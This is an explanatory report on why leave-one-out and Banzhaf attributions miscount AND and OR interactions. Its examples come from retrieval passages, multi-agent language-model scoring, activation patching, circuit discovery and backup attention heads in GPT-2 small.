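# Why leave-one-out and Banzhaf attributions do not add up to the total effect under AND and OR interactions

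## Sharing out a joint effect: the basic definitions

An attribution rule is a formula that scores each contributor to a joint result. The best-known rules come from cooperative game theory, where economists and political scientists used them to divide profits and compare the power of voters. Machine-learning researchers now apply the same formulas to the parts of an AI system, such as the passages in a prompt, the examples in a training set, the attention heads of a language model (small units that carry information from one word to another), or the agents in a team working on one task. Under two common rules, leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, the scores often don't add up to the total effect, although people tend to read them as shares of it.

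The problem appears with as few as two contributors. Suppose a language model has to name the city where a bridge's builder had its headquarters, and a search system gives it two passages. In the first case, one passage names the builder and the other gives that company's address, so the model needs both to answer correctly. In the second case, each passage states the city, so either one is enough. In both cases, the pair takes the model from a wrong answer to a right one, and an even split of the credit looks sensible. But removing a single passage makes the answer wrong in the first case and changes nothing in the second.

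Neither situation is unusual. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), a study of how language models use retrieved documents, calls it unrealistic to treat those documents as independent, because documents that answer the same query tend to overlap.

### Participants, outcomes and what "absent" means

A participant is any unit that can be present or absent and receives a score. N is the set of all participants, and n is their number. The coalition value v(S) is the outcome measured when exactly the participants in set S are present. The total effect is v(N) − v(∅), the outcome with everyone present minus the outcome with no one present. The marginal contribution of participant i to a set S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in the outcome when i joins S.

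The value v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In an AND effect, the model needs both passages, so v({1,2}) = 1 and v is 0 for every smaller set. In an OR effect, either passage suffices, so v({1}), v({2}) and v({1,2}) all equal 1, and only v(∅) is 0.

Two choices come before any scoring, and one is which outcome to explain. In *MaxShapley* (2025), a method for crediting the sources behind AI-generated search answers, the scores explain the answer the system displayed rather than the reference answer from the dataset. A passage that leads the model into an error can therefore receive high credit.

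The other choice is the baseline, which is what stands in for an absent participant. An experimenter can simply leave a passage out of the prompt, but removing an attention head is harder because the rest of the network still needs some input from it. The experimenter can set the head's output to zero, fix it at its average over many prompts, or replace it with its output on another prompt. These baselines give different scores. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two heads' outputs, where head A outputs 3 on this prompt and 2 on average, and head B outputs 1 on this prompt and 1 on average. With zero as the baseline, A accounts for 3 and B for 1, so the total effect is 4. With the average as the baseline, A accounts for 1 and B for 0, so the total effect is 1. Because the baseline changes both the scores and the total they have to match, a score with no stated baseline is hard to interpret,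 whatever rule produced it.

### Leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley

The leave-one-out score is the drop in the outcome when one participant goes and all the others stay:

leave-one-out score of i = v(N) − v(N∖i)

Leave-one-out is a single marginal contribution, measured in one setting. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) call it the counterfactual value in *Dimensions of Power*, a survey of attribution rules for explaining AI systems.

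The Banzhaf value looks at every setting. It is the participant's marginal contribution averaged equally over all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of the other participants:

Banzhaf value of i = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [v(S∪i) − v(S)], summed over all S ⊆ N∖i

The Shapley value averages over orders instead of sets. Imagine the participants joining one at a time, with every order equally likely, and record what each adds on arrival. The average for participant i works out as

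Shapley value of i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S∪i) − v(S)], summed over all S ⊆ N∖i

where |S| is the number of participants in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

The Banzhaf and Shapley values use the same marginal contributions and differ only in their weights, which can be far apart. With eight participants, each one has 128 possible sets of companions, and the Banzhaf value weights each set 1/128. Sets of three or four companions make up 70 of the 128, so together they receive more than half of the total weight. The Shapley value gives each set size, from zero to seven companions, a total weight of 1/8, split equally among the sets of that size. The empty set therefore has a weight of 1/8, while each of the 35 sets of three has a weight of 1/280.

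When the participants do not interact, none of this matters. Say the model gives the right answer with probability 0.1 when it has no passages, 0.4 with passage 1 alone, 0.3 with passage 2 alone and 0.6 with both. Passage 1 adds 0.3 and passage 2 adds 0.2, whatever else is in the prompt. The calculations for passage 1 are:

- leave-one-out: 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3
- Banzhaf: ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.3
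- Shapley: ½ × (0.4 − 0.1) + ½ × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.3

Passage 2 gets 0.2 from all three rules in the same way, and 0.3 + 0.2 is the total effect, 0.6 − 0.1. The agreement has a simple cause: every marginal contribution of a given passage is the same number, and any average of equal numbers returns that number. (The Banzhaf and Shapley lines are identical for another reason too. With only two participants the formulas coincide for any outcome whatever, and they part from three participants on.)

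### Four properties, and the one that fails

Game theorists compare rules by the properties they satisfy. Efficiency means that the scores always sum to the total effect. Symmetry means that two participants get the same score if they make the same marginal contribution to every set that contains neither of them. Linearity means that if the outcome is a weighted sum of two other outcomes, each participant's score is the same weighted sum of its scores for those two. The null-participant property means that a participant whose presence never changes the outcome gets zero.

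The Shapley value satisfies linearity, symmetry, the null-participant property and efficiency. Leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value satisfy all of these except efficiency. Their linearity follows from their formulas, and Naudot and colleagues confirm that both satisfy symmetry and the null-participant property.

A passage that never affects the answer scores zero under leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley. The error in leave-one-out and Banzhaf is in the total they assign to the passages that do affect it. For the two passages that the model needs together, leave-one-out gives each the full effect. *The Shapley Value*, a set of game theory course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses the same pattern to show why no one can simply pay people their marginal contributions. For the two interchangeable passages, leave-one-out gives each zero. The null-participant property guarantees that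 a null participant scores zero, but this second example shows that a participant can score zero without being null.

Lloyd Shapley's original axioms do not separate the requirement that scores sum to the total effect from the requirement that a null participant score zero. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms, and the one labelled efficiency implies both requirements. It says that if a group T settles the outcome alone, so that v(S) = v(S∩T) for every S, the scores inside T must sum to v(T). This condition holds for the set N of all participants and also for N without a null participant. The scores in each set must therefore sum to v(N), so the null participant's score must be zero. It helps to state the two requirements separately because leave-one-out and Banzhaf give null participants zero, but their scores need not sum to the total effect.

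A correct total also does not guarantee a useful explanation. Naudot and colleagues describe three features whose outcome is 1 when one or two of them are present and 0 when none or all three are. Adding a feature raises the outcome when the other two are absent and lowers it when both are present, so its Banzhaf value is zero. The total effect is also zero, so the Banzhaf values add up correctly. The Shapley values are zero too, because three interchangeable features must share the total equally.

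### Interaction terms

To see where a wrong total comes from, it helps to break the outcome into pieces that belong to particular groups. The interaction term m(T) is the part of the outcome that belongs to group T jointly and to none of its smaller subgroups. Game theorists also call it the Möbius transform or the Harsanyi dividend. One equation defines all the terms at once:

v(S) − v(∅) = Σ m(T), summed over all non-empty T ⊆ S

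Solving the equation from the smallest sets upwards gives each term in turn. For a single participant, m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅). This is the add-one-in score, the rise in the outcome when that participant joins the empty set. For a pair, m({1,2}) is the pair's effect minus the two single terms, or v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅). Larger groups follow the same pattern. Setting S = N shows that the interaction terms add up to the total effect.

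| Case | m({1}) | m({2}) | m({1,2}) | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive example above | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two-way AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-way OR | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The −1 in the OR row corrects a double count and does not mean that the passages harm each other. Either passage alone produces a right answer, so the two single terms add up to two right answers, but both passages together produce only one.

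All three rules are linear, so their scores for any outcome are the sums of their scores for the separate terms m(T). A rule's error in the total is therefore the sum of its errors on those terms. Even for a complicated system of overlapping passages or heads, we only need to work out how much of a single joint term the rule distributes. Null participants cause no difficulty, because a participant is null exactly when every term that includes it is zero.

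These terms also depend on the baseline. Suppose an outcome is the product of two heads' outputs, both equal to 1 on this prompt and 0.5 on average. With zero as the baseline, the outcome is a pure AND, and m({1,2}) = 1 is the only non-zero term. With the average as the baseline, v(∅) is 0.25, and m({1}), m({2}) and m({1,2}) are each 0.25. The two single-head terms then make up two thirds of the total effect, although the network is the same.

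### Why Banzhaf values were never meant to sum to one

The Shapley value comes from Shapley's 1953 paper on cooperative games, and game theorists widely interpret it as a player's expected share of a fixed prize. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, trace the Banzhaf value to a 1946 article by Lionel Penrose, a researcher in genetics and psychiatry who was considering how nations should vote in a world assembly. Penrose measured a voter's power by how far the voter's chance of being on the winning side exceeds one half. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, that excess is half the probability that the voter is decisive, meaning that changing that vote alone would reverse the result. Penrose later doubled the measure, making it equal to that probability.

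Mainstream writers overlooked the article. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer concerned with the principle of one person, one vote, arrived at much the same idea independently in 1965. The version in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (Banzhaf, 1968) is the fraction of all voting combinations in which a voter could change the outcome by voting differently. This matches the formula above exactly if v(S) is 1 when a bill passes with exactly the members of S voting yes, and 0 when it fails. Every marginal contribution is then 0 or 1, so the average over all sets is the proportion of them in which the voter tips the result. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) explains that Banzhaf's index depends on the number of ways a voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley version depends on the number of orders of support in which the voter is pivotal.

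These probabilities need not sum to one, because several voters can be decisive in the same vote and sometimes nobody is. Their sum is the average number of decisive voters. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, compare two rules for a committee of three. Each member is decisive with probability 1/4 if bills need unanimity and 1/2 if they need only a majority, so the sums are 3/4 and 3/2. The committee can vote in eight possible ways. Under unanimity, all three members are decisive when everyone votes yes, a lone opponent is decisive in three other cases, and nobody is decisive in the remaining four, so the average is 6/8. Under majority rule, both members on the winning side are decisive in each of the six split votes, so the average is 12/8.

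This is a strength in a measure of influence. A member of the majority-rule committee has twice the influence of a member of the unanimous one, but the Shapley value is 1/3 in both. However, Banzhaf values cannot be added to find the power of a bloc. Under the 1958 rules of the European Council of Ministers, France and Germany each had a power of 5/16 and Belgium had 3/16, which sums to 0.8125. Felsenthal and Machover calculate that the three voting as a bloc would have had a power of 0.75.

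Banzhaf mostly cared about ratios, such as the 3.312 in the title of his 1968 article, which compares a New York voter's power with a citizen's elsewhere in the country. Rescaling the scores doesn't change these ratios. Later writers rescaled the scores to sum to one and treated them as shares of a fixed quantity. Felsenthal and Machover call this improper and admit to having done it themselves.

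## Why leave-one-out gives everyone full credit for an AND and no one credit for an OR

Leave-one-out takes only n + 1 measurements for n participants, one with everyone present and one after each single removal. The scores don't depend on what happens in smaller sets.

An AND effect worth 1 among n participants has v(N) = 1 and v(S) = 0 for every smaller set S. Removing any one participant destroys the effect, so leave-one-out gives each participant a score of 1, and the scores sum to n. Naudot and colleagues use the three-way case, where the scores sum to 3 but the total effect is 1, to show that leave-one-out violates efficiency. If a model needs ten passages to complete a calculation, the scores sum to ten times the total effect.

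In an OR effect among two or more participants, v(∅) = 0 and every other set has the value 1. If any one participant leaves the full group, someone who can produce the effect remains, so every leave-one-out score is 0 and the scores sum to 0. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, imagine three language-model agents that all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent 0, while the Shapley value gives each one 14/3.

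Their experiments contain real OR interactions. Three agents answered a medical question, and another model marked every combination of their answers against a list of criteria. One criterion, worth 7 points, was to recognise that persistent arm ulcers in someone from the North African desert may indicate cutaneous leishmaniasis, a parasitic skin infection. Agents A and B recognised this and agent C did not, so every combination that included A or B earned the points. On this criterion, leave-one-out gives A and B nothing, while the Shapley value gives them 3.5 points each.

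In another example from the same work, the Shapley values of A, B and C are 3, 11 and 0, and the leave-one-out scores are 0, 8 and 0, which add up to 6 less than the total of 14. This shortfall seems to come from redundancy between A and B, although Jiang and colleagues present it as a failure that occurs even without redundancy. If C has no effect in any combination, then to fit both lists of scores, A alone must earn 6 points, B alone 14, and the two together 14. B can earn everything that A can, which is an OR effect worth 6 points inside a larger score.

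### How many times each interaction term counts

The interaction terms m(T) explain both errors. The total effect v(N) − v(∅) is the sum of all the terms, and v(N∖i) − v(∅) is the sum of the terms for groups that do not include i. Subtracting one from the other leaves the groups that do include i:

leave-one-out score of i = Σ m(T), summed over all T ⊆ N that contain i

Now add the scores of all n participants. The term for a group of three appears in three scores, once for each member. In general m(T) appears |T| times:

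sum of leave-one-out scores = Σ |T| × m(T)

total effect = Σ m(T)

error in the sum = Σ (|T| − 1) × m(T)

All three sums run over the non-empty groups T ⊆ N. The leave-one-out sum counts each single participant's term once, so those terms cause no error, but it counts a pair's term twice, a ten-way term ten times, and so on.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) prove this for occlusion, a form of leave-one-out common in image recognition. Occlusion replaces one input, such as a pixel, with a baseline value and records the change in the network's output. Their toy example is a network that recognises study rooms. A book adds 3 to the output by itself, and a book, a desk and a lamp together add another 2, so the total effect is 5. Removing only the book lowers the output by 5, and removing only the desk or only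 the lamp lowers it by 2, so the scores sum to 9. The sum is 4 too high because the 2 that the three objects add together is counted three times instead of once.

Deng and colleagues also analyse a version of occlusion that averages the change over many baselines. Averaging makes the score depend less on one arbitrary baseline, but it doesn't correct the total, because each baseline has its own interaction terms and the sum counts each one |T| times.

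The sum of the leave-one-out scores is less obvious when the interaction terms have different signs. A game in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) has three players. Players 1 and 3 are worth nothing alone, and player 2 is worth 2. The pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3} are worth 5, 6 and 7, and all three players together are worth 10. The interaction terms are 2 for player 2, then 3, 6 and 5 for the pairs, and −6 for the trio. The leave-one-out scores are 3, 4 and 5, which sum to 12. Counting each term once for each player in it gives the same sum: 2 + 2 × (3 + 6 + 5) − 3 × 6 = 12.

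It may seem odd that a rule which counts every joint term too often gives an OR effect nothing at all. The explanation is that it counts the negative terms too often as well. Let xᵢ be 1 if participant i is present and 0 if not. An OR effect occurs unless everyone is absent, so

v = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ)

Multiplying this out produces one term for every non-empty group, equal to +1 if the group has an odd number of members and −1 if it has an even number. With three participants, there are three single terms of +1, three pair terms of −1 and one three-way term of +1. They add up to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the correct total. Participant 1 appears in one single term, two pair terms and the three-way term, so its leave-one-out score is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. The same cancellation happens with any larger number n of participants, because the terms that contain participant 1 sum to (1 − 1)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

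In the two-passage OR, the pair's correction of −1 should apply once, but leave-one-out subtracts it from both passages and nothing remains.

### When the sum is too high and when it is too low

A real model's outcome can contain thousands of positive and negative terms, and nobody will measure them all. We can still predict the direction of the error if we know how marginal contributions change as a set grows.

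Suppose the participants join one at a time in the order 1, 2, …, n, and let Sᵢ be the set of the first i participants, with S₀ = ∅. The total effect is the sum of what each one adds on arrival:

v(N) − v(∅) = Σ [v(Sᵢ) − v(Sᵢ₋₁)], summed over i = 1 to n

When the scores are added up, every outcome between v(∅) and v(N) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is always the full effect, v(N) − v(∅). *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (Moehle, Boyd and Ang, 2021) discusses scores of this kind as a way to credit the features of an investment strategy. However, the scores depend on the order of the features, which is arbitrary. In a two-way OR, whichever feature comes first gets all the credit.

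Participant i's contribution on arrival is what it adds to Sᵢ₋₁, while its leave-one-out score is what it adds to N∖i, which contains all of Sᵢ₋₁ and usually other participants.

- If a participant's marginal contribution never shrinks when others join the set, i adds at least as much to N∖i as it did on arrival. This holds for every i, so the leave-one-out scores sum to the total effect or more.
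- If a participant's marginal contribution never grows when others join the set, every inequality reverses. The scores then sum to the total effect or less.

An outcome is supermodular if each participant's contribution grows as others join, and submodular if it shrinks. An AND effect is supermodular because a participant adds nothing until all the others are present, and then adds 1. An OR effect is submodular because the first participant to join adds 1 and later ones add nothing.

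The two errors also differ in how large they can get. If adding a participant never lowers the outcome, each leave-one-out score lies between zero and the total effect, so the sum of all n scores lies between zero and n times the total effect. A pure OR reaches the lower limit, where leave-one-out misses the whole effect, and a pure AND reaches the upper limit, where the scores add up to n times the effect.

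The sum can be wrong even when neither condition holds. In the three-player game above, player 3 adds 0 to the empty set, 6 to player 1, and 5 to players 1 and 2 together. This contribution grows and then shrinks, so the proof doesn't apply, but the scores still add up to 2 more than the total effect.

### Spare participants and errors that cancel

Many joint effects lie between AND and OR. Suppose a system accepts an answer once three agents vote for it. With exactly three supporters, removing any one of them blocks the answer, so each scores 1 and the scores sum to 3. If a fourth agent also votes for the answer, the system still accepts it after losing any one supporter, so all four score 0. The original three agents vote exactly as before, and the total effect is still 1.

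When an effect worth 1 needs at least k of n participants, the leave-one-out scores sum to k if n = k and to 0 if n is larger. An AND is the case k = n, and an OR is the case k = 1. For any k in between, a participant adds 0 to a set of fewer than k − 1 others, 1 to a set of exactly k − 1, and 0 to a larger set, a pattern that neither bound covers.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of spare agents by giving every agent in a workflow an identical clone. In a setup with four original agents, the rank correlation between the leave-one-out scores and the Shapley values fell from 0.443 to 0.000, where 1 is perfect agreement. The zero follows from the test's design, because each clone covers for its original, which makes every leave-one-out score zero and leaves no ranking to compare. The 0.443 is more informative because it shows that the rankings agreed only moderately without clones.

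The errors can also cancel. Suppose participants 1 and 2 produce an AND effect worth 1, participants 3 and 4 produce an OR effect worth 1, and the outcome is the sum of the two.

| Participant | Leave-one-out | Add-one-in | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 (AND) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 (OR) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The leave-one-out scores sum to the total effect of 2 only because the AND term adds 1 too much and the negative OR term subtracts 1 too much. The scores give all the credit to participants 1 and 2, although the two pairs contribute equally. A researcher who checked only the sum would wrongly conclude that the scores divided the credit fairly.

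### Add-one-in scores make the opposite error

The add-one-in column in the table reverses the leave-one-out column. An add-one-in score is the participant's single term m({i}), so the sum of these scores counts each single-participant term once and leaves out every joint term. For an n-way AND, no participant produces any effect alone, so all the scores are 0. For an n-way OR, each participant produces the whole effect alone, so the scores sum to n. Moehle and colleagues, who call the rule one-at-a-time attribution, show that for a two-way OR the add-one-in scores sum to 2 and the leave-one-out scores sum to 0, while the correct total is 1.

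The bounds are also reversed for add-one-in scores. When i arrives in the sequence, it joins a set that contains the empty set, so the same argument applies with the empty set as the comparison. The add-one-in scores therefore sum to at most the total effect when contributions grow as the set grows, and to at least the total effect when they shrink.

Leave-one-out treats AND effects as add-one-in treats OR effects, and vice versa, because the two rules perform the same calculation, one on departures and the other on arrivals. We can define a new outcome w(S) = v(N) − v(N∖S), the loss when the members of S leave. The add-one-in score of i for w is v(N) − v(N∖i), which is also i's leave-one-out score for v. If v is an AND, any departure causes the full loss, so w is an OR. If v is an OR, there is a loss only when everyone leaves, so w is an AND.

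Comparing a participant's leave-one-out and add-one-in scores can distinguish AND, OR and independent effects. A participant in a pure AND has a high leave-one-out score and an add-one-in score of zero, and a participant in a pure OR has the reverse. If the two scores are equal and non-zero, the participant may be acting on its own. For a pair, the leave-one-out score minus the add-one-in score equals the interaction term m({1,2}).

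Moehle and colleagues give illustrative figures for turnover, the amount of trading an investment strategy does. Turnover is 2 with both of two features off, 30 with only the first on, 38 with only the second on, and 43 with both on, so the total effect is 41. The add-one-in scores are 28 and 36, which sum to 64, while the leave-one-out scores are 5 and 13, which sum to 18. Each feature's score is 23 lower under leave-one-out, so the interaction term is −23 and the features largely duplicate each other. With only two features, the average of each feature's two scores is also its Shapley value. Here the averages are 16.5 and 24.5, which sum to 41.

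Researchers who study neural networks run both kinds of test. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains how to overwrite part of a network's internal activity with values saved from a run on another prompt. Noising inserts values from an altered prompt into a normal run. It resembles leave-one-out, and it identifies both inputs to an AND but neither input to an OR. Denoising inserts normal values into a run on the altered prompt. It resembles add-one-in, and it identifies both inputs to an OR but neither input to an AND. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret noising as a test of which parts are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of which are sufficient to restore it. Both AND and OR patterns occur in transformers, the networks behind current language models. For example, a backup head can take over from a disabled one, which is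 an OR pattern.

Running both tests on ten participants takes only 22 measurements, compared with 1,024 for every possible set. However, both tests can miss the same effect. If an effect needs any two of four participants, neither removing one from the full set nor adding one to the empty set changes the outcome, so every score is zero under both rules. Each participant here belongs to three pair terms of 1, three trio terms of −2 and one four-way term of 3. These sum to 3 − 6 + 3 = 0, the same total as for a participant with no effect. To find such a threshold, an experimenter has to test sets of intermediate size.

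### The question that leave-one-out answers correctly

A leave-one-out score still gives the exact effect of removing one participant while all the others stay. Naudot and colleagues compare several rules for scoring individual participants, which they call power indices, and leave-one-out is the only one that guarantees this information. They suggest it may be the right choice when someone will use the scores to make direct decisions about individual features.

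Their examples show how the Shapley value can fail at this task. Suppose the outcome is 1 when feature 1 is present alone or when features 2 and 3 are present without it, and 0 otherwise. With all three features present, removing feature 1 raises the outcome from 0 to 1. Its leave-one-out score is −1, which correctly reflects this change. Its Shapley value is 0, because adding it to the empty set raises the outcome by 1, adding it to the other two features lowers the outcome by 1, and the two cases have equal weight.

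Measuring the effect of removing each agent helps a developer choose which one most needs a backup. Jiang and colleagues tested a medical workflow in which five agents worked in sequence, and the fourth recommended the next step and set the safety limits. When they removed each agent in turn and reran the workflow, the fourth accounted for about 78% of the summed losses. Its share was only about 22% under their own Shapley-style measure, which uses a model to trace whose content supported the final answer. That measure is more useful for finding out where the answer's content came from.

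A leave-one-out score correctly measures the effect of removing one passage, but people also use it to predict the effect of removing several. In a two-way OR, both passages have a score of zero, and deleting both because of those scores would eliminate the effect.

Every participant can score zero even when the participants affect the outcome. Naudot and colleagues construct a game with three features in which the outcome is 1 if feature 2 or feature 3 is present alone, and 0 for every other set. With all three present, the outcome is 0, and it stays 0 when any one of them is removed, so every feature scores zero. The total effect is also 0, so checking the sum does not reveal the problem. In an OR, the scores are also all zero, but their sum visibly differs from the total effect.

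Naudot and colleagues call the missing property "success", meaning that some participant should have a non-zero score unless the outcome is zero for every set. When adding a participant never lowers the outcome, the Shapley and Banzhaf values always meet this requirement, but leave-one-out can fail it, as the OR shows. Leave-one-out is sure to meet it only if every addition raises the outcome. Even then, its scores can be much too small to add up to the total effect. If the probability of a right answer is 0.10 with no passages, 0.90 with either of two passages and 0.91 with both, each passage scores 0.01, and together they account for 0.02 of a total effect of 0.81.

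Lawyers have long known that the but-for test, which asks whether a harm would have happened without a particular event, has the same difficulty. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, an event passes the test when its leave-one-out score is 1. In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered whether insurance policies covered business losses from COVID-19 and the public health measures against it. Some policies covered only the consequences of disease within a certain distance of the business. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed national restrictions even without the cases in any one area, so the local cases had not caused the losses.

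The court rejected this use of the test. One of its examples was a group of twenty people who push a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No single person's push is necessary or sufficient, but the court considered it appropriate to call each of them a cause. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. In this report's terms, it is a threshold effect with six or seven spare participants, and everyone's leave-one-out and add-one-in scores are zero.

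The but-for test works much better for AND effects than for OR effects. If an accident required two people's mistakes, both mistakes pass the test, and it is consistent to say that each one caused the accident. A problem arises only when someone has to divide the damages and treats each finding as a claim to the full amount.

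## What single ablations miss inside language models

In a language model, experimenters often use a part's activation (its numerical output) on another prompt as the baseline for when that part is absent. They take a clean prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and a corrupted prompt that changes the landmark, such as "The Louvre is in". A part has its clean activation when it is present and its corrupted activation when it is absent. The outcome v could be the model's score for "Rome" minus its score for "Paris". Then v(N) is this difference on the clean run, and v(∅) is the difference on the corrupted run.

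Noising one part of the clean run measures that part's leave-one-out score, and denoising one part of the corrupted run measures its add-one-in score. Heimersheim and Nanda interpret these tests in terms of AND and OR, and later work on language models builds on their interpretation.

The match is exact for parts that work side by side, but looser when one part feeds another. Noising makes such a chain look like an AND effect, while denoising gives all the credit to the last part. In a toy example from the same guide, a small network completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score for "Prize". Noising any one of these four parts (either word, the head or the neuron) breaks the completion, so each gets full credit and their scores sum to four times the effect. Denoising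 gives credit only to the neuron, which restores the completion by itself because its saved activation already contains the results of the earlier steps.

### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, run both experiments on the connections between parts. They treat the network as a graph in which each edge carries the output of one part, the sender, to another part, the receiver. A circuit is a small set of edges that can perform a task without the rest of the network. Edges that meet at the same receiver form an AND gate or an OR gate if their senders have an AND or an OR effect on it, and an ADDER gate if each sender contributes its own amount, whatever the others do.

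Chen and colleagues build all three gates in a toy network with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER. If x is the sum of the inputs, the receiver works as follows:

| Gate | Receiver's output | Both heads | First only | Second only | Neither | m({1,2}) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
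| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

They classify a real model's edges by searching for a circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Edges found only by noising are AND edges, those found only by denoising are OR edges, and those found by both are ADDER edges. This applies the previous section's comparison of leave-one-out and add-one-in scores to a whole network.

Most existing search methods use noising alone, so they lose OR edges. Some estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place, and so miss the whole gate. A greedy search tests edges one at a time and deletes those that seem not to matter. It deletes the first OR edge it tests because another edge can still activate the gate, but it has to keep the last one, so which edge survives depends on the search order. Chen and colleagues repeated their searches with 30 random seeds and found that noising-only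 circuits varied more from run to run than circuits found with both interventions. With one method and circuits of 1,000 edges, two noising-only circuits differed by about 90 more edges on average than two circuits found with both interventions.

Chen and colleagues tested the labels on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model should, for example, continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each receiver, they removed either one or two edges of the same gate at random, repeated this 30 times, and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

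- In AND gates, removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one.
- In OR gates, removing one edge did little damage.
- In ADDER gates, removing two edges did much more damage than removing one.

The OR result is weak evidence because an edge is labelled OR partly for having little effect when the noising search removes it. The AND and ADDER results are stronger evidence, since the labelling never compares the effect of one removal with that of two.

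Earlier researchers had worked out what many of the heads in this circuit do, so Chen and colleagues could check what each gate combines. AND gates mostly join parts with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text, needs input both from heads that detect a repeated word and from heads that track the previous word. OR gates almost always join parts with the same function, such as several seemingly interchangeable induction heads that feed a single later head.

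Finding the missing OR edges did not clearly improve faithfulness, which is how well the circuit reproduces the model's output. Chen and colleagues admit that this makes it hard to call their circuits better than existing ones. But the extra edges can hardly raise faithfulness, because one working edge of an OR gate already produces the full effect. The benefit appeared when Chen and colleagues deleted the circuit from the model, which reduced performance more than deleting a noising-only circuit of the same size.

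The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is much smaller than the noising circuit, it leaves out many ADDER edges, which then look like AND edges. If it is much larger, ADDER edges look like OR edges. Chen and colleagues compared a noising circuit of 100 edges with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges. They got acceptable results when the sizes were about equal, so they matched the sizes in their other experiments. But if two circuits have exactly the same number of edges, the number found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising. The method would then label as many edges AND as OR in any network, so we can't use it to learn which kind is more common. The method also has no label for an effect that needs any two of four edges. Neither intervention detects such an effect when it changes one edge at a time.

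### Heads that matter only after others are gone

In GPT-2 small, three attention heads called name movers help write "Mary" as the answer in the same task. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures performance by the margin between the model's logits (raw scores) for the right name and the wrong one. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, from 2.57 in the intact model to 2.29.

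Eight other heads, known as backup name movers, compensate for most of the loss. Their direct contribution to the margin rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

This is an example of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues called it the Hydra effect in 2023 and, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, found that backups restore about 70% of what the original part contributed. Suppose that a main head contributes 10 to the output and that an inactive backup restores 7 when the main head is removed. Removing only the main head lowers the output by 3, and removing only the backup changes nothing, so leave-one-out detects the main head but misses the backup. The two scores sum to 3, although removing both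 heads lowers the output by 10.

Gong and colleagues look for backups with a method they call conditional co-ablation. They measure the effect of removing each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and rank the heads by how much the effect has grown:

growth for head i = size of i's effect with the main heads gone − size of i's effect in the intact model

The size of an effect is a weighted sum of squared changes in the scores of all possible next words, with more weight on words that had a high probability in the intact model. Calculating it therefore doesn't require the right answer.

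The interaction terms explain why the comparison works. Take an outcome with a single value, and let M be the set of main heads. With the main heads gone, i's effect is the sum of m(T) over groups that contain i and no member of M. In the intact model, it is the sum over all groups that contain i. The change is therefore

[v(N∖M) − v(N∖(M∪i))] − [v(N) − v(N∖i)] = −Σ m(T), summed over all T that contain i and at least one member of M

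In a two-way OR, the pair term is −1, so removing one participant increases the other's effect by 1. In a two-way AND, the pair term is +1, so removing one participant reduces the other's effect by 1. Gong and colleagues prove an equivalent result for the model's full list of word scores. Two measurements per head capture the combined effect of all these interactions, in groups of every size, without separating them. For the 141 heads that are not name movers, this takes 284 evaluations of the model on the test prompts, or about six seconds on one GPU.

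They compared several rankings by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head (0.5 for random guessing).

| What the ranking uses | AUC for the eight backups |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the other intact-model scores tested | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
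| Growth in the effect when the name movers go | 0.941 |
| Growth in the effect when matched control heads go | 0.40 |

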